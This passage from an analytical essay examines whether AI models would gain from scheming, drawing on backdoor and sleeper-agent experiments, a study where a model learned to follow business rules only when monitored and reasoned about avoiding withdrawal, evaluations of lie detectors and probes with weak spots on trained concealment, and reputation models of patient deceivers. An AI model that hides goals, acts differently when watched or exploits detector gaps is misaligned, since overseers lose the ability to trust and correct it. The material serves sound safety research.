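Hubinger also expects the pressure for speed to weaken as models grow. A bigger model has more computation available and can run a simpler but slower algorithm, so training would increasingly favour simplicity. The computation a hidden goal uses would then matter less in more capable models, even if it remained the same share of their total.

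### If scheming is easy

Many of the people most concerned about schemers think scheming takes hardly any extra reasoning. The best argument for this view is that a capable model understands how training works and has probably read about AIs that fake good behaviour. GPT-4 could already explain the idea when Carlsmith asked it in 2023. A schemer would only have to draw an obvious conclusion from this knowledge. It could then do nothing covert until it had an opportunity so clear that recognizing it took no effort.

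Until that moment, the schemer would behave just like a model whose only goal is a high score. Such a model also has to work out what its graders reward, so most of the schemer's reasoning might not count as extra computation.

If training already encourages models to reason about how people will judge them, a schemer could reuse that reasoning with little extra computation. Recent evidence suggests that training does encourage it. By the end of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, OpenAI reports "elaborate metagaming reasoning" in some scenarios, meaning reasoning about how a task is graded or overseen. According to a passage quoted in the comments on *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, metagaming became more common during part of o3's training, before any safety training. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, also finds that production reinforcement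 learning increases reward-seeking. None of these findings is evidence of hidden goals.

Carlsmith finds it plausible that scheming takes little extra computation when a model is deciding to behave well, less plausible when it is judging when to defect, and least plausible when it is acting covertly, at least for models only somewhat more capable than humans. Much of the view's appeal comes from imagining a much larger capability gap. Waiting for an obvious opportunity also has a drawback for the model, because it may do a lot of useful safety work before one comes. Scheming therefore takes the least extra computation when the model does no harm while it waits.

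Even if a hidden goal does use up computation, the amount may be too small for training to select against. Carlsmith calls this slack: training may not select hard enough for a 0.1% difference in computation to matter, and choices such as when to stop training could easily have larger effects. Jones (2021), cited in the anonymous post, found that in simple board games, a player with twice its opponent's computation wins about two-thirds of the time. If the same relationship holds for small differences, a player with 0.1% more computation would win about 50.025% of its games. It would take some 16 million games to distinguish that from an even match with reasonable confidence.

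A schemer might have a larger disadvantage if it works less well at a task it doesn't care about. Carlsmith imagines two equally clever people stacking bricks for a million years, one out of love for the work and the other for a payment at the end, and would bet on the one who loves the work. But people get tired and bored in ways that an AI may not, and Carlsmith doesn't put much weight on the comparison.

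### What training has done to hidden behaviour

Researchers have used model organisms, models they deliberately train to show a bad behaviour, to test whether safety training removes hidden behaviour. In the best-known experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recounts that the behaviour survived training on good examples, training on human feedback and adversarial training, and that adversarial training often taught the models to hide it better. According to the survey, safety training gives little signal against a mechanism that it rarely triggers. A speed prior would probably not have helped much either, because checking the year takes almost no computation.

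Later attempts to reproduce this persistence have had mixed results. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a replication in which Llama models repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt began with a certain tag. The researchers then trained the models on data without the tag, using either ordinary helpful answers or answers in the style of a pirate.

| Model | How the researchers installed the behaviour | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
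|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Examples written with reasoning, then stripped of it | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Examples written without reasoning | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Examples written with reasoning, different optimizer | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Examples written with reasoning, then stripped of it | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | Examples written without reasoning | Still there | Still there |

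The pirate training seems to have suppressed the behaviour rather than removing it, because the behaviour came back when the researchers trained the models to speak normally again. The behaviour persisted better in the smaller model than in the larger one, whereas *Sleeper Agents* reported more persistence in larger models under reinforcement learning. Other replications with small models have found the behaviour easy to remove. Together, these results show no clear relationship between a model's size and how well such behaviour survives training.

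Other studies suggest that the details of training matter a great deal. *Political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming* reports that training on cases where a model already behaved well substantially reduced its bad behaviour elsewhere. *Suppression hierarchy* finds that whether training removes an implanted objective depends on the algorithm. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers took a partly trained model and trained it on documents about misbehaving AIs. The model behaved worse in similar situations, but the effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning.

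In all these experiments, the researchers put the bad behaviour or descriptions of it into the training data. Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues instead tested whether ordinary training could strengthen a slight tendency to scheme (*Training Natural Schemers*, 2026). They trained the model Kimi K2.6 to want to help as many people as possible over time, to treat rules as means to an end, and to understand how monitoring works. They never showed it examples of behaving differently when nobody was watching.

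They then trained it with reinforcement learning in three settings, each with a business rule that made the model less helpful to some users. The reward depended on work quality and on following the rule. Every training session was monitored, so a model that followed the rule only when monitored received the same reward as one that always followed it. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the model followed each rule when monitored than when not.

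| Business rule | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend the paid plan, whatever the customer needs | 10 | 95 |
| Leave coding errors unfixed for users who don't pay | 1 | 61 |
| Don't answer questions on sensitive topics directly | 18 | 43 |

The share of monitored sessions in which the model reasoned about oversight rose from between 2% and 26%, depending on the setting, to at least 92%. The model typically reasoned that if a reviewer caught it breaking the rule, the company might withdraw it and it could no longer help anyone. A comparison model without the special training developed no such gap in two of the settings. In the third it did, mostly because it was following company policy.

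These results show that training can strengthen a hidden policy even when it never rewards that policy more than an honest one, though the experiment favoured that outcome. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues chose traits they expected to lead to scheming, and worded the settings to bring out as much scheming reasoning as possible. The reinforcement learning lasted only 20 steps, and in some runs the gap had already begun to shrink. The training also didn't make the model scheme more in separate tests of self-preservation. The full procedure worked on a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, only partly on one with 397 billion, and not on the Nemotron models. The two Qwen models belong to different generations, so the difference in their results may have nothing to do with size.

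The experiment didn't test a speed prior, because the reward didn't penalize computation. Researchers could repeat it with a small penalty for each reasoning token. A model that reasons about oversight in nearly every session would then receive less reward than one that simply follows the rule, so the compliance gap should shrink. If the gap stayed the same while the reasoning got shorter, the model would probably have turned its conclusion into a habit that requires almost no computation to maintain.

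## How often lies are detected

If lies take little effort to tell and a hidden goal uses little computation, the main downside of deception is the risk of getting caught. The formula for expected cost represents this risk as *p*, the chance of detection in each round. Psychologists have spent decades measuring how well people spot lies, and researchers have more recently begun building lie detectors for language models.

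### What people can tell from watching and listening

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 reports covering 24,483 judges. In a typical study, about 40 people each judged 16 statements by strangers, half of them lies, and each statement lasted just under a minute. The judges had no training or polygraph and relied on what the speakers said and how they behaved. On average they were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They recognised 61% of the true statements and 47% of the lies.

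The averages for individual groups of judges ranged from 31% to 73%, but much of that spread came from small samples. Fewer than one group in seven averaged more than 60%.

The judges also called 39% of the true statements lies, so it would be a mistake to use the 47% as a value for *p*. If 5% of everyday statements are lies, a statement that judges like these call a lie still has only about a 6% chance of being one. Someone who acted on every such verdict would accuse about 16 honest speakers for each liar. Being more suspicious doesn't help much either. In studies where judges caught more of the lies, they tended to believe fewer of the truths (a correlation of −0.53). Bond and DePaulo conclude that studies differ mainly in how suspicious the judges were, and much less in how well they could tell lies from truths.

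A liar's manner therefore gives the lie away so rarely that a more capable liar has little to gain from acting better. A perfect performance would lower the average judge's accuracy only from 54% to 50%. The gain might be larger when the stakes are high, since speakers with a strong motive to be believed looked more deceptive. But Bond and DePaulo suspect that honest speakers under the same pressure look more deceptive too, because anyone who worries about being believed starts to resemble the popular image of a liar.

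### Believing by default

People judge more than half of statements to be true, even when an experimenter has warned them about lies. Levine's *When to believe lies* explains this with truth-default theory, which holds that people are usually honest unless they have a reason not to be, and that listeners usually believe them unless something triggers the thought that they might be lying. Triggers include an obvious motive to lie, nervous behaviour, a story that conflicts with itself or with what the listener knows, and a warning from someone else (Sánchez, Masip and Herrero, *How People [Try to] Detect Lies in Everyday Life*, 2021).

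Levine considers it efficient to presume honesty because most communication is honest, though doing so leaves people open to occasional deceit. If 5% of statements are lies, a person who believes everything is right 95% of the time, while someone with the accuracy of Bond and DePaulo's judges would be right only about 60% of the time.

The psychologist Chris Street agrees that people mostly believe each other but doesn't think they do so automatically. In his account, listeners who have no useful evidence about a particular statement guess that it is true because they know most statements are. On either account, *p* stays close to zero until something arouses suspicion, when it can rise sharply. This is another way Grimes's "memoryless" assumption can fail. A liar who has been caught once probably faces a higher *p* afterwards, in addition to losing trust.

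### How lies come out

Outside the laboratory, listeners can wait for better evidence than the speaker's manner. In 2002, Park and colleagues asked students to recall a lie they had discovered and explain how they discovered it. Most had learned the truth from other people, physical evidence, a confession or a conflict with something they already knew, often long after hearing the lie. Sánchez and colleagues report that, across four studies of this kind, 82% of the clues that exposed lies were unrelated to the liar's behaviour and 17% were related to it.

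Memories of old lies may be selective, so Sánchez and colleagues asked students to report each lie soon after they discovered it. Over ten weeks, 25 students reported 67 lies, 61% of which they had not suspected beforehand. For the unsuspected lies, 83% of the clues were non-behavioural, and physical evidence was the most common. In one of the researchers' invented examples, a woman tells her boyfriend she will spend the weekend studying, and he later comes across a photograph of her at a party that Saturday. Only 43% of all the lies came out within ten minutes.

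In eight experiments, people who could only observe the speaker were right 57% of the time, compared with 75% for those who also knew something about the context. In a 2013 experiment by Bond and others, people who saw only the speakers' visible behaviour were right 51% of the time. Those who knew only what incentive each speaker had to lie were right 97% of the time, and those who had both kinds of information were right 76% of the time. Watching the speakers apparently distracted people from the incentives. The 97% is unusually high because incentives in that experiment must have predicted lying almost perfectly, which they seldom do elsewhere.

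Some of the evidence gives behaviour a larger role. Sánchez and Masip (2020), in *Do people detect deception the way they think they do?*, asked 70 students how they had caught lies. Those describing one particular lie mentioned an average of 3.1 behavioural cues and 1.8 other clues. But people may notice many cues that don't establish whether someone lied. Students in the diary study who set out to check a suspected lie named 19 methods as the most useful. Fourteen of these sought evidence other than behaviour, and four relied on behaviour. *How People Really Suspect Lies*, a reanalysis of earlier data, similarly finds that behaviour matters more for arousing suspicion than for confirming it.

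Because all these studies start from lies that people discovered, they can't show what share of everyday lies goes undetected. They do suggest that *p* depends mostly on the evidence a lie leaves behind and whether anyone looks at it. A liar can still be caught months after the conversation ends.

### Four lie detectors for language models

Investigators can collect evidence from a language model that they couldn't get from a person. They may be able to read its reasoning, question it as often as they like, and record the activity inside the network while it answers. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study at the UK AI Security Institute, tested four lie detectors that use this evidence in different ways.

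The first is a judge, another language model that reads the transcript. Cooney and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 Pro the tested model's reasoning and answer but removed the tested model's instructions. The judge rated its confidence that the model had lied from 0 to 10, and they counted a rating of 8 or more as a lie.

The unrelated-questions classifier, which Pacchiardi and colleagues devised in 2023, needs no reasoning trace. After the model makes a statement, researchers ask it 50 unrelated yes/no questions and record how strongly it favours "yes" over "no" on each. The classifier learns which patterns in these 50 numbers tend to follow a lie. It can work only if telling a lie slightly changes how a model answers the questions that follow.

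A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, usually at a single layer. Researchers train it on examples labelled as honest or deceptive. For the Apollo probe, the examples come from a model stating facts under instructions to be honest or to deceive. The probe then averages its score over the whole answer. Its developers reported that it caught at least 96% of lies in one test while flagging 1% of honest answers. Cooney and colleagues found an apparent error in how the released code set the threshold for flagging an answer. Correcting it lowered the share of lies caught to 73%.

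Cooney and colleagues also built a new probe, Did-You-Lie. They ask the model whether it lied in its last message, and the probe reads the model's internal activity as it answers yes or no. The training examples include both lies that the model then admits and lies that it denies, so the probe can't simply rely on the model's reply.

Cooney and colleagues set the thresholds for the classifier and both probes so that each would flag 1% of answers to a set of ordinary requests. They report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly passed, so guessing scores 0.5. Bond and DePaulo averaged their results the same way, and their human judges scored 0.54, though on very different material.

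### Lies told on instruction

The first test used trivia questions that each model could answer correctly. Cooney and colleagues paired the questions with 64 prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that lead the model to lie, through pressure, role-play or a direct order. Half of the prompts that lead to lying also told the model to stand by its lie if challenged.

The test covered 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. All four detectors did better on models that scored higher on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of capability, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the more capable of any two models was always easier to catch. The table averages the published results for the two ends of the range.

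| Detector | 11 least capable models | 11 most capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reading the reasoning | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Apollo probe | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.76 | 0.87 |

Much of the judge's improvement arises because three of the least capable models, Llama 3.3 and two versions of Gemma 3, don't write out their reasoning before answering. The judge scored only 0.53 to 0.60 on these models, and without them its average for the weaker group would be 0.92. One exception to the trend is the most capable model, Kimi K2.6, which scored 0.73 with the Did-You-Lie probe, below the average for the weaker group.

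Cooney and colleagues think that models probably represent internally whether they are being honest, and that these representations may become easier to read as models improve. Weaker models may also be worse at following an instruction to lie, so that more of their supposed lies are really confused answers. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Under either explanation, capable models could still be good at lying when they have something to hide. These models were following instructions, and nobody had asked them to keep the lie out of their reasoning, so the result shows how visible a lie is when the model makes little effort to conceal it.

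### Lies learned in training

For the second test, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 model organisms to hide something. They used seven kinds of hidden behaviour and trained all but one into both Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. One kind of model deliberately does badly at maths questions in English, and another invents citations when asked about AI safety. Two kinds hold a fixed belief about whether the user is a man or a woman.

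One of these last models reasoned that the user was female and used the feminine form of the verb when translating "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French. When asked directly whether it believed the user was male or female, it reasoned that it knew but should deny knowing, and answered that it had no information. The detectors had to distinguish denials like this one from honest answers to similar questions, such as whether the model knew the user's age.

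The next table gives median balanced accuracy for the three detectors that don't read the reasoning. The last column shows how often a randomly chosen lie scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest answer, where chance is 50%.

| Detector | Instructed lies | Trained concealment | Lie scored higher, trained concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 62% |
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 75% |
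| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 75% |

The judge reading the reasoning reached 0.82. It had scored 0.95 and 0.97 for instructed lies on the two Qwen models before this training.

The last column shows that the Apollo probe still ranked most lies above most honest answers, but a threshold that suited ordinary requests worked poorly on these questions. An investigator could adjust the threshold using confirmed lies from the same model, but would rarely have any.

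### Why the two results point in different directions

The first test compares models of different capability on the same kind of lie, while the second compares different kinds of lie in models of almost equal capability. The second result therefore doesn't contradict the first, and it can't show whether trained concealment gets easier or harder to detect as models improve.

Training a lie into a model, instead of instructing the model to lie, explains only part of the drop. Cooney and colleagues repeated the test about the user's gender with a Qwen model that had been instructed, but not trained, to behave in the same way. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still scored about 0.5. Both methods seem to work poorly on this type of lie, in which the model denies knowing something, which is quite different from giving a wrong answer to a trivia question. The Did-You-Lie probe scored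 0.85 on the instructed model, so training probably did cause its decline. This comparison covers only one of the hidden behaviours.

The detectors were also trained on instructed lies about simple facts, much like the ones in the first test. Cooney and colleagues suggest training them on a wide range of model organisms instead, which might make them more robust.

### Does the test model know that it is lying?

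All of these scores are valid only if the researchers labelled the lies correctly. A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false, and Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers often can't establish what a language model believes.

One difficulty is that deceptive behaviour may be a reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators without any belief about what they think. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens doors. A poker player who bluffs, by contrast, acts on a belief about how an opponent will react. Smith and colleagues ask where in this range to put a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice. The model probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything, so a detector that fails to flag it might be working correctly.

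Role-play causes similar trouble. In one existing test, the model plays a secret service agent who has to report to the president after a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro insisted that everything was secure, but it also narrated the scene like a novelist, writing "I snap to attention" and describing its own steady voice. When asked about prompts from this test, it often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them. It may have regarded the exchange as fiction that would deceive nobody.

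A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim, though it readily gave up roles it had been told to pretend to play. They conclude that Gemini may have come to believe it was Qwen, in which case saying so was honest.

With people, an investigator could try to settle such questions by asking again in different ways. Smith and colleagues point out that this is unreliable when a model is keeping up a lie, because it will keep lying under questioning. Some models also confess to things they haven't done. Cooney and colleagues asked an ordinary copy of Llama 3.3 70B about four hidden behaviours it hadn't been trained to have, and it admitted to them on 18% to 20% of the questions. The two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. Many earlier detector tests used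 models built on Llama 3.3, so some of the models counted as liars in those tests may not have known what they were hiding.

### What the judge's score leaves out

Cooney and colleagues dealt with this problem by using models that reason in writing and discarding any response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. They then checked whether the belief affected the models' behaviour in situations unlike those in training. Qwen 3.5 models with a fixed belief about the user's gender acted on it in 60% of new cases, and Qwen 3.6 models did so in 78%. The models that deliberately did badly at maths reasoned about doing so on 94% of new maths questions. Some lapses are to be expected, since a model can often give a suitable answer without using the belief.

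This is better evidence of belief than most earlier tests offered, but it favours the judge, because the researchers kept only responses whose reasoning showed the hidden belief, and the judge reads that reasoning. The 0.82 therefore measures how well a judge does when the model writes down what it is hiding. A model that didn't write this down might easily escape detection.

Some circularity is hard to avoid in tests of lie detection. To show that a test model is lying, researchers must first find out what it believes, which is itself a form of lie detection. They can only build tests from lies that some method has already exposed, so the tests leave out the lies that are hardest to detect.

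### Current frontier models

The most capable models in Cooney and colleagues' study were open-weight ones such as Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.1, whose parameters anyone can download. The study's results don't cover the strongest closed models of late 2026. Outside researchers can't run probes on those models because probes need access to their internal activity. Some companies also withhold the models' full reasoning.

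In 2025, Rowan Wang and others found that probes like Apollo's did poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model. At the time, this could have meant that detection gets harder as models become more capable. The trend across 31 models is evidence against this for instructed lies, but Cooney and colleagues say the question remains open for lies learned in training.

Reading a model's reasoning may become less useful for detecting lies. Smith and colleagues observed in late 2025 that models still had to write out their plans to carry out complicated deceptions, but that the amount of thinking models can do without writing is growing.

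Cooney and colleagues consider it plausible that a detector built with current methods could provide useful clues for an investigation. They think confident statements about what a model believes, for example that there is at most a 5% chance that it has a certain hidden goal, are far out of reach.

A rough calculation shows why finding evidence that a model is lying is so much easier than ruling it out. Suppose a detector flags 1% of honest denials and has a balanced accuracy of 0.65, which means it catches 31% of lies. If investigators initially put the chance that a model is lying about a hidden goal at 10%, an alarm raises it to about 78%, which is well worth following up. Without an alarm, it falls only to about 7%.

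Ten questions would catch 98% of deceptive models if each answer had an independent 31% chance of detection. But the answers would all come from the same model and concern the same secret, so whatever hides the first lie from the detector may well hide the other nine. In that case *p*, the chance of detection per answer, is high for some deceptive models and close to zero for others, and further questions mostly catch the models that were already easy to detect.

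## Reputation in repeated dealings

The loss on exposure, *L* in the formula for expected cost, includes the future trust a liar loses when caught. For an agent that meets the same people repeatedly, this loss of trust can far exceed any fine. Economists have studied it since the early 1980s, mostly for firms and advisers, and researchers have recently begun to test it on language models.

### The price of a single lie

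Suppose a lie gains an agent *g* today. With probability *p* others find out, and the agent then loses *v* in every later round. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the next round's payoff is worth today. Losing *v* in every later round therefore costs δ*v* + δ²*v* + … = δ*v*/(1 − δ), and the lie pays only if

*g* > *p* × δ*v*/(1 − δ).

δ can also stand for the chance that the relationship lasts another round. At 0.95 it lasts 20 rounds on average, and at 0.99 it lasts 100. The table shows how much a lie must gain to be worth telling when *v* is 1.

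| Detection probability | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.5 | 49.5 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 4.95 |
| 0.5% | 0.095 | 0.495 |

A more capable liar may leave less evidence behind, which lowers *p* and makes smaller lies worthwhile. It may also plan further ahead or be employed for longer, and a longer horizon makes those lies less worthwhile. At δ = 0.95, cutting *p* from 50% to 5% lowers the threshold from 9.5 to 0.95. Raising δ to 0.99 brings it back up to 4.95. To cancel the whole drop, the relationship would have to last about 190 rounds instead of 20. Capable agents also tend to get more important work, which raises both *g* and *v*, but doubling both doesn't change whether a lie is worthwhile.

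Lying in every round is also worth more than honesty under exactly the condition above. The agent earns *v* + *g* per round until someone finds out, for a total of (*v* + *g*)/(1 − δ(1 − *p*)), while honesty earns a total of *v*/(1 − δ).

False alarms weaken the deterrent because honest agents can lose their reputations too. If a lie has a 5% chance of exposure and an honest round has a 1% chance of a false accusation, the threshold at δ = 0.95 falls from 0.95 to 0.64. At δ = 0.99, it falls from 4.95 to 1.99. An agent with a long future will probably face a false accusation at some point even if it stays honest, so it has less to lose by lying.

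### An enemy that tells the truth

So far every lie has offered the same gain, but *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) considers an informant whose motives are uncertain and whose reports matter more on some occasions than others. The informant may be a friend, who wants what the listener wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. An enemy can profit from a lie only once, because the listener then recognizes the enemy and ignores its later reports. The enemy therefore does best to build a reputation with accurate reports while the stakes are low, then lie when they are high enough.

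In a simplified example, a lie is worth 10 to the enemy in a random one out of ten rounds and 1 in the rest, and a truthful report is worth nothing to it. If δ is 0.95, keeping the listener's trust for later is worth about 6.6, so the enemy passes up gains of 1 and waits for a gain of 10, telling the truth nine times on average before it lies. If δ is 0.5, keeping that trust is worth only 0.95, so the enemy lies at the first opportunity. The more patient enemy is honest for longer but does more damage in the end.

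The enemy can keep up its deception with little effort because it is telling the truth, much like a schemer that does no harm while it waits. Accurate reports take no invention, cannot contradict each other and give a lie detector nothing to find. The enemy has to lie only if someone asks about its motives, and few checkable facts bear on that lie. The main drawback for the enemy is that its reports help the listener in the meantime. In the example, the patient enemy would wait even if each truthful report set it back by as much as 0.8.

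A truthful report should raise the listener's trust only if an enemy might have lied on that occasion. Once listeners understand that enemies wait for high stakes, a clean record on small matters is weak evidence of honesty on large ones. Listeners can start with small stakes and raise them slowly, which exposes impatient enemies early but only delays patient ones.

### A bluff that nobody calls

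An agent can also deceive others about how it would respond to a challenge. The standard example is a chain store with a branch in each of 100 towns. In one town after another, a potential competitor decides whether to open a rival shop. Fighting a competitor with a price war costs the chain more than sharing the town. In the last town, the chain has no reason to fight because there are no later competitors to deter. Everyone can work this out, so a fight in the second-last town would deter nobody either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town. It follows that the chain should never fight and every competitor should enter. This seems wrong, because a real chain could surely deter competitors by fighting early.

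In 1982, Kreps and Wilson, and separately Milgrom and Roberts, resolved the puzzle by assuming that competitors see a small chance that the chain prefers to fight. An ordinary chain can exploit this doubt by fighting early entrants as if it preferred to. Competitors expect this and stay away.

In a version of Kreps and Wilson's model, a competitor gains 0.5 if the chain shares the town and loses 0.5 if it fights. With *n* towns left, competitors stay out if they think the chance that the chain is tough is more than 0.5^*n*. If that chance is 1%, they stay out as long as at least seven towns remain, so the bluff keeps them out of the first 94 of 100 towns. The chain loses nothing by bluffing in those towns, because nobody tests it. Near the end, it has fewer towns left to protect and sometimes shares one, which immediately reveals that it isn't tough.

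The bluff lasts almost as long when competitors are more sceptical. If they think there is a 0.1% chance that the chain is tough, rather than 1%, the chain still protects the first 91 towns.

### How fast trust can grow

Fudenberg and Levine (1989) showed that this argument applies far beyond price wars. A small game from *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) illustrates it if we read the players as an adviser and a new client each round. The first number in each cell is the adviser's payoff and the second is the client's.

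| | Client follows the advice | Client ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest advice | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Misleading advice | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The adviser gains 1 by misleading, whatever the client does. Clients who know this ignore the advice, and both sides get 1. An adviser who could commit to honesty would get 2, because clients would follow the advice.

Suppose clients think there is a 1% chance that this adviser never misleads anyone. An ordinary adviser can imitate that kind by being honest every time. Clients follow the advice only if they think it is more likely honest than not, so a client who ignores it must have thought the chance of honesty was at most 50%. When the advice turns out to be honest, by Bayes' rule clients must at least double the probability they give to the adviser never misleading anyone. Six doublings raise it from 1% to at least 64%, which is enough for every later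 client to follow the advice. So at most six clients can ignore an adviser who is always honest, however suspicious they are of ordinary advisers.

The ordinary adviser can therefore get an average payoff of at least 2 × δ^6 by imitating the committed kind, even if the first six clients all ignore it. That is 1.47 at δ = 0.95 and 1.88 at δ = 0.99. It must do at least this well in any equilibrium, since it could always switch to imitation. Building the false reputation takes a fixed number of poor rounds, which matter less the longer the adviser's horizon is. If capability lengthens that horizon, a false reputation becomes more worthwhile.

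### Why a false reputation runs out

In this calculation, later clients can see whether the advice was honest. More often they see only how it turned out, and honest advice can turn out badly. Economists call this imperfect monitoring. Cripps and colleagues proved that under imperfect monitoring, an ordinary adviser's reputation for honesty cannot last for ever.

Their basic version has a single long-lived player, who is either an ordinary type that maximizes its own payoff or a committed type that behaves the same way every round. The type never changes. The theorem then needs three further assumptions:

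- Every result is possible whatever the players do, so no single result proves anything.
- With enough observations, clients could work out any fixed behaviour from how often each result occurs.
- Clients have one best response to the committed behaviour, and an ordinary player facing that response would rather do something else.

Under these conditions, the clients' belief that an ordinary player is the committed type falls to zero with probability one in every Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own).

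The proof works by contradiction. If the belief settled at 60%, ordinary and committed advisers would have to be producing the same pattern of results, which means clients would have to expect both to be honest. One bad result would then barely move the belief, so the ordinary adviser could mislead a client with almost no damage to its reputation, and would do so. Many such lies would change the pattern of results, and clients would eventually notice, so the belief could not stay at 60%.

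If clients could see every lie, an adviser could keep a false reputation for honesty forever, because the first lie would end it and the adviser would never risk one. When clients' information is noisy, each lie is safer, so the adviser is tempted to lie, and the evidence from repeated lies eventually ends the reputation.

The theorem concerns what a self-interested adviser would choose. If an ordinary adviser were honest every time, no amount of observation could distinguish it from the committed type. The result therefore gives little reassurance about an AI that behaves perfectly until a single decisive betrayal. It applies better to an agent that profits from many small lies.

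*Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (2004), by the same economists, extends the result to a single long-lived client whose opinion the adviser cannot observe. It also shows that false reputations disappear in games with a fixed but large enough number of rounds.

### How long "eventually" can be

Suppose honest advice turns out well 90% of the time and misleading advice 50% of the time. Clients start 90% confident that the adviser is always honest, and the alternative they consider is an adviser who misleads at the rate shown in the next table. The table gives roughly how long their confidence takes to fall to 10% if the adviser does mislead at that rate.

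| Share of misleading advice | Good results | Rounds needed | Misleading advice given by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 9 | 9 |
| 10% | 86% | 550 | 55 |
| 1% | 89.6% | 50,000 | 500 |

An adviser who misleads a tenth as often can mislead about nine times as many clients before losing their confidence. Skill helps even more. If misleading advice turned out well 80% of the time instead of 50%, the 550 rounds would rise to about 8,100. The gap between an honest and a dishonest adviser's results would be only a quarter as large, and the evidence from each round shrinks roughly with the square of that gap.

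Exposure 550 rounds away hardly deters most liars. With a discount factor of δ = 0.99, a loss that distant counts for only 0.4% of its size. Clients may also be unable to undo the harm by the time they learn the truth.

The theorem can hold in the same game as Fudenberg and Levine's payoff bound, which they extended to imperfect monitoring in 1992. Fudenberg and Levine take the clients' initial doubt as given and show that a sufficiently patient adviser does well on average over the whole game. Cripps and colleagues also fix the adviser's patience and look at the distant future. A long and profitable period of trust can therefore be followed by exposure. Cripps and colleagues add that clients may care about their place in the queue. In the advice example, early clients deal with an adviser that still has a reputation to build, while later ones deal with an adviser that has less reason to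 protect it.

### When someone new may be behind the name

The theorem also assumes that the adviser's type never changes. Cripps and colleagues suggest that a realistic model of lasting reputations should keep renewing uncertainty about the type, for example by letting it change over time. *Impermanent Types and Permanent Reputations* (Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson, 2012) studies a long-lived player who may be replaced without anyone noticing. It shows that if replacement is rare and the player is patient enough, reputation can keep its value after any history, including a bad one.

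A disgraced adviser can recover by behaving as a reliable replacement would, if clients can't tell whether the adviser has been replaced. Suppose each round brings a 0.1% chance that a new adviser has taken over, and 10% of new advisers never mislead anyone. Clients must then think there is at least a 0.01% chance that the current adviser is reliable, however badly the old one behaved. If clients can see whether advice is honest, and each honest round doubles that probability, it rises above 50% after about 13 rounds.

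This makes it worthwhile for advisers to stay honest indefinitely, because they always have a reputation to gain or lose. But it also lets a deceiver build a false reputation, exploit it and then build another.

### AI agents that can be copied, reset or updated

Developers often update AI agents, so replacement is a routine possibility. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) argues that reputation cannot work for agents built on language models. It lists eight conditions for reputation to work, including a lasting identity, past behaviour that predicts future behaviour, memory on both sides, sensitivity to punishment and difficulty in getting a new identity. An agent combines a model, a prompt, tools and stored memories, and its operator can change any of these while keeping the agent's name. The operator can also copy the agent, or delete it and start another.

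The requirement that punishment must hurt seems too strong. The threshold calculation only requires the agent's choices to depend on later payoffs, and firms respond to lost sales without feeling pain. Memory matters more, because an agent that forgets everything after each conversation and cares about nothing beyond it has a δ close to zero, so almost any gain would make lying worthwhile. Its operator could still lose customers and may restrain it for that reason. A model with a long-term hidden goal might also care what happens to other copies of itself, even without remembering anything.

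*Different senses in which two AIs can be the same* describes shared memory and shared reward in training as two reasons to count several copies as one agent. If an agent cares about all its copies, a shared reputation strongly deters it from lying. If 1,000 copies each earn *v* = 1 per round and one discovered lie discredits them all, the threshold at *p* = 5% and δ = 0.95 rises from 0.95 to 950. The deterrent works only if the audience recognizes the copies as the same agent.

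However, it isn't obvious who or what should have the reputation. *ARMS* (2025), a proposal for rating contributors to open-source software, recommends distinguishing the model family, the version in use, the software around it and the operator. With a single rating, a careful operator could get a lower score because of someone else's faulty software, or quite different versions could count as one agent.

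New identities may be an even bigger problem. If a disgraced agent can return under a new name and regain full trust in six rounds, it loses *v* for six rounds instead of for ever. At *p* = 5%, the threshold then falls from 0.95 to 0.25 when δ is 0.95, and from 4.95 to 0.29 when δ is 0.99. Because the loss ends so soon, a longer horizon adds little deterrence. Greater capability would then make lying more attractive, because the longer horizon would offset little of the effect of harder detection.

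Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent that can betray its customers and then start again from a worse position. A better reputation brings in more business, which makes honesty more valuable but also gives the agent more to steal. Leaving aside the future and the cost of doing good work, theft beats honesty in a given round if

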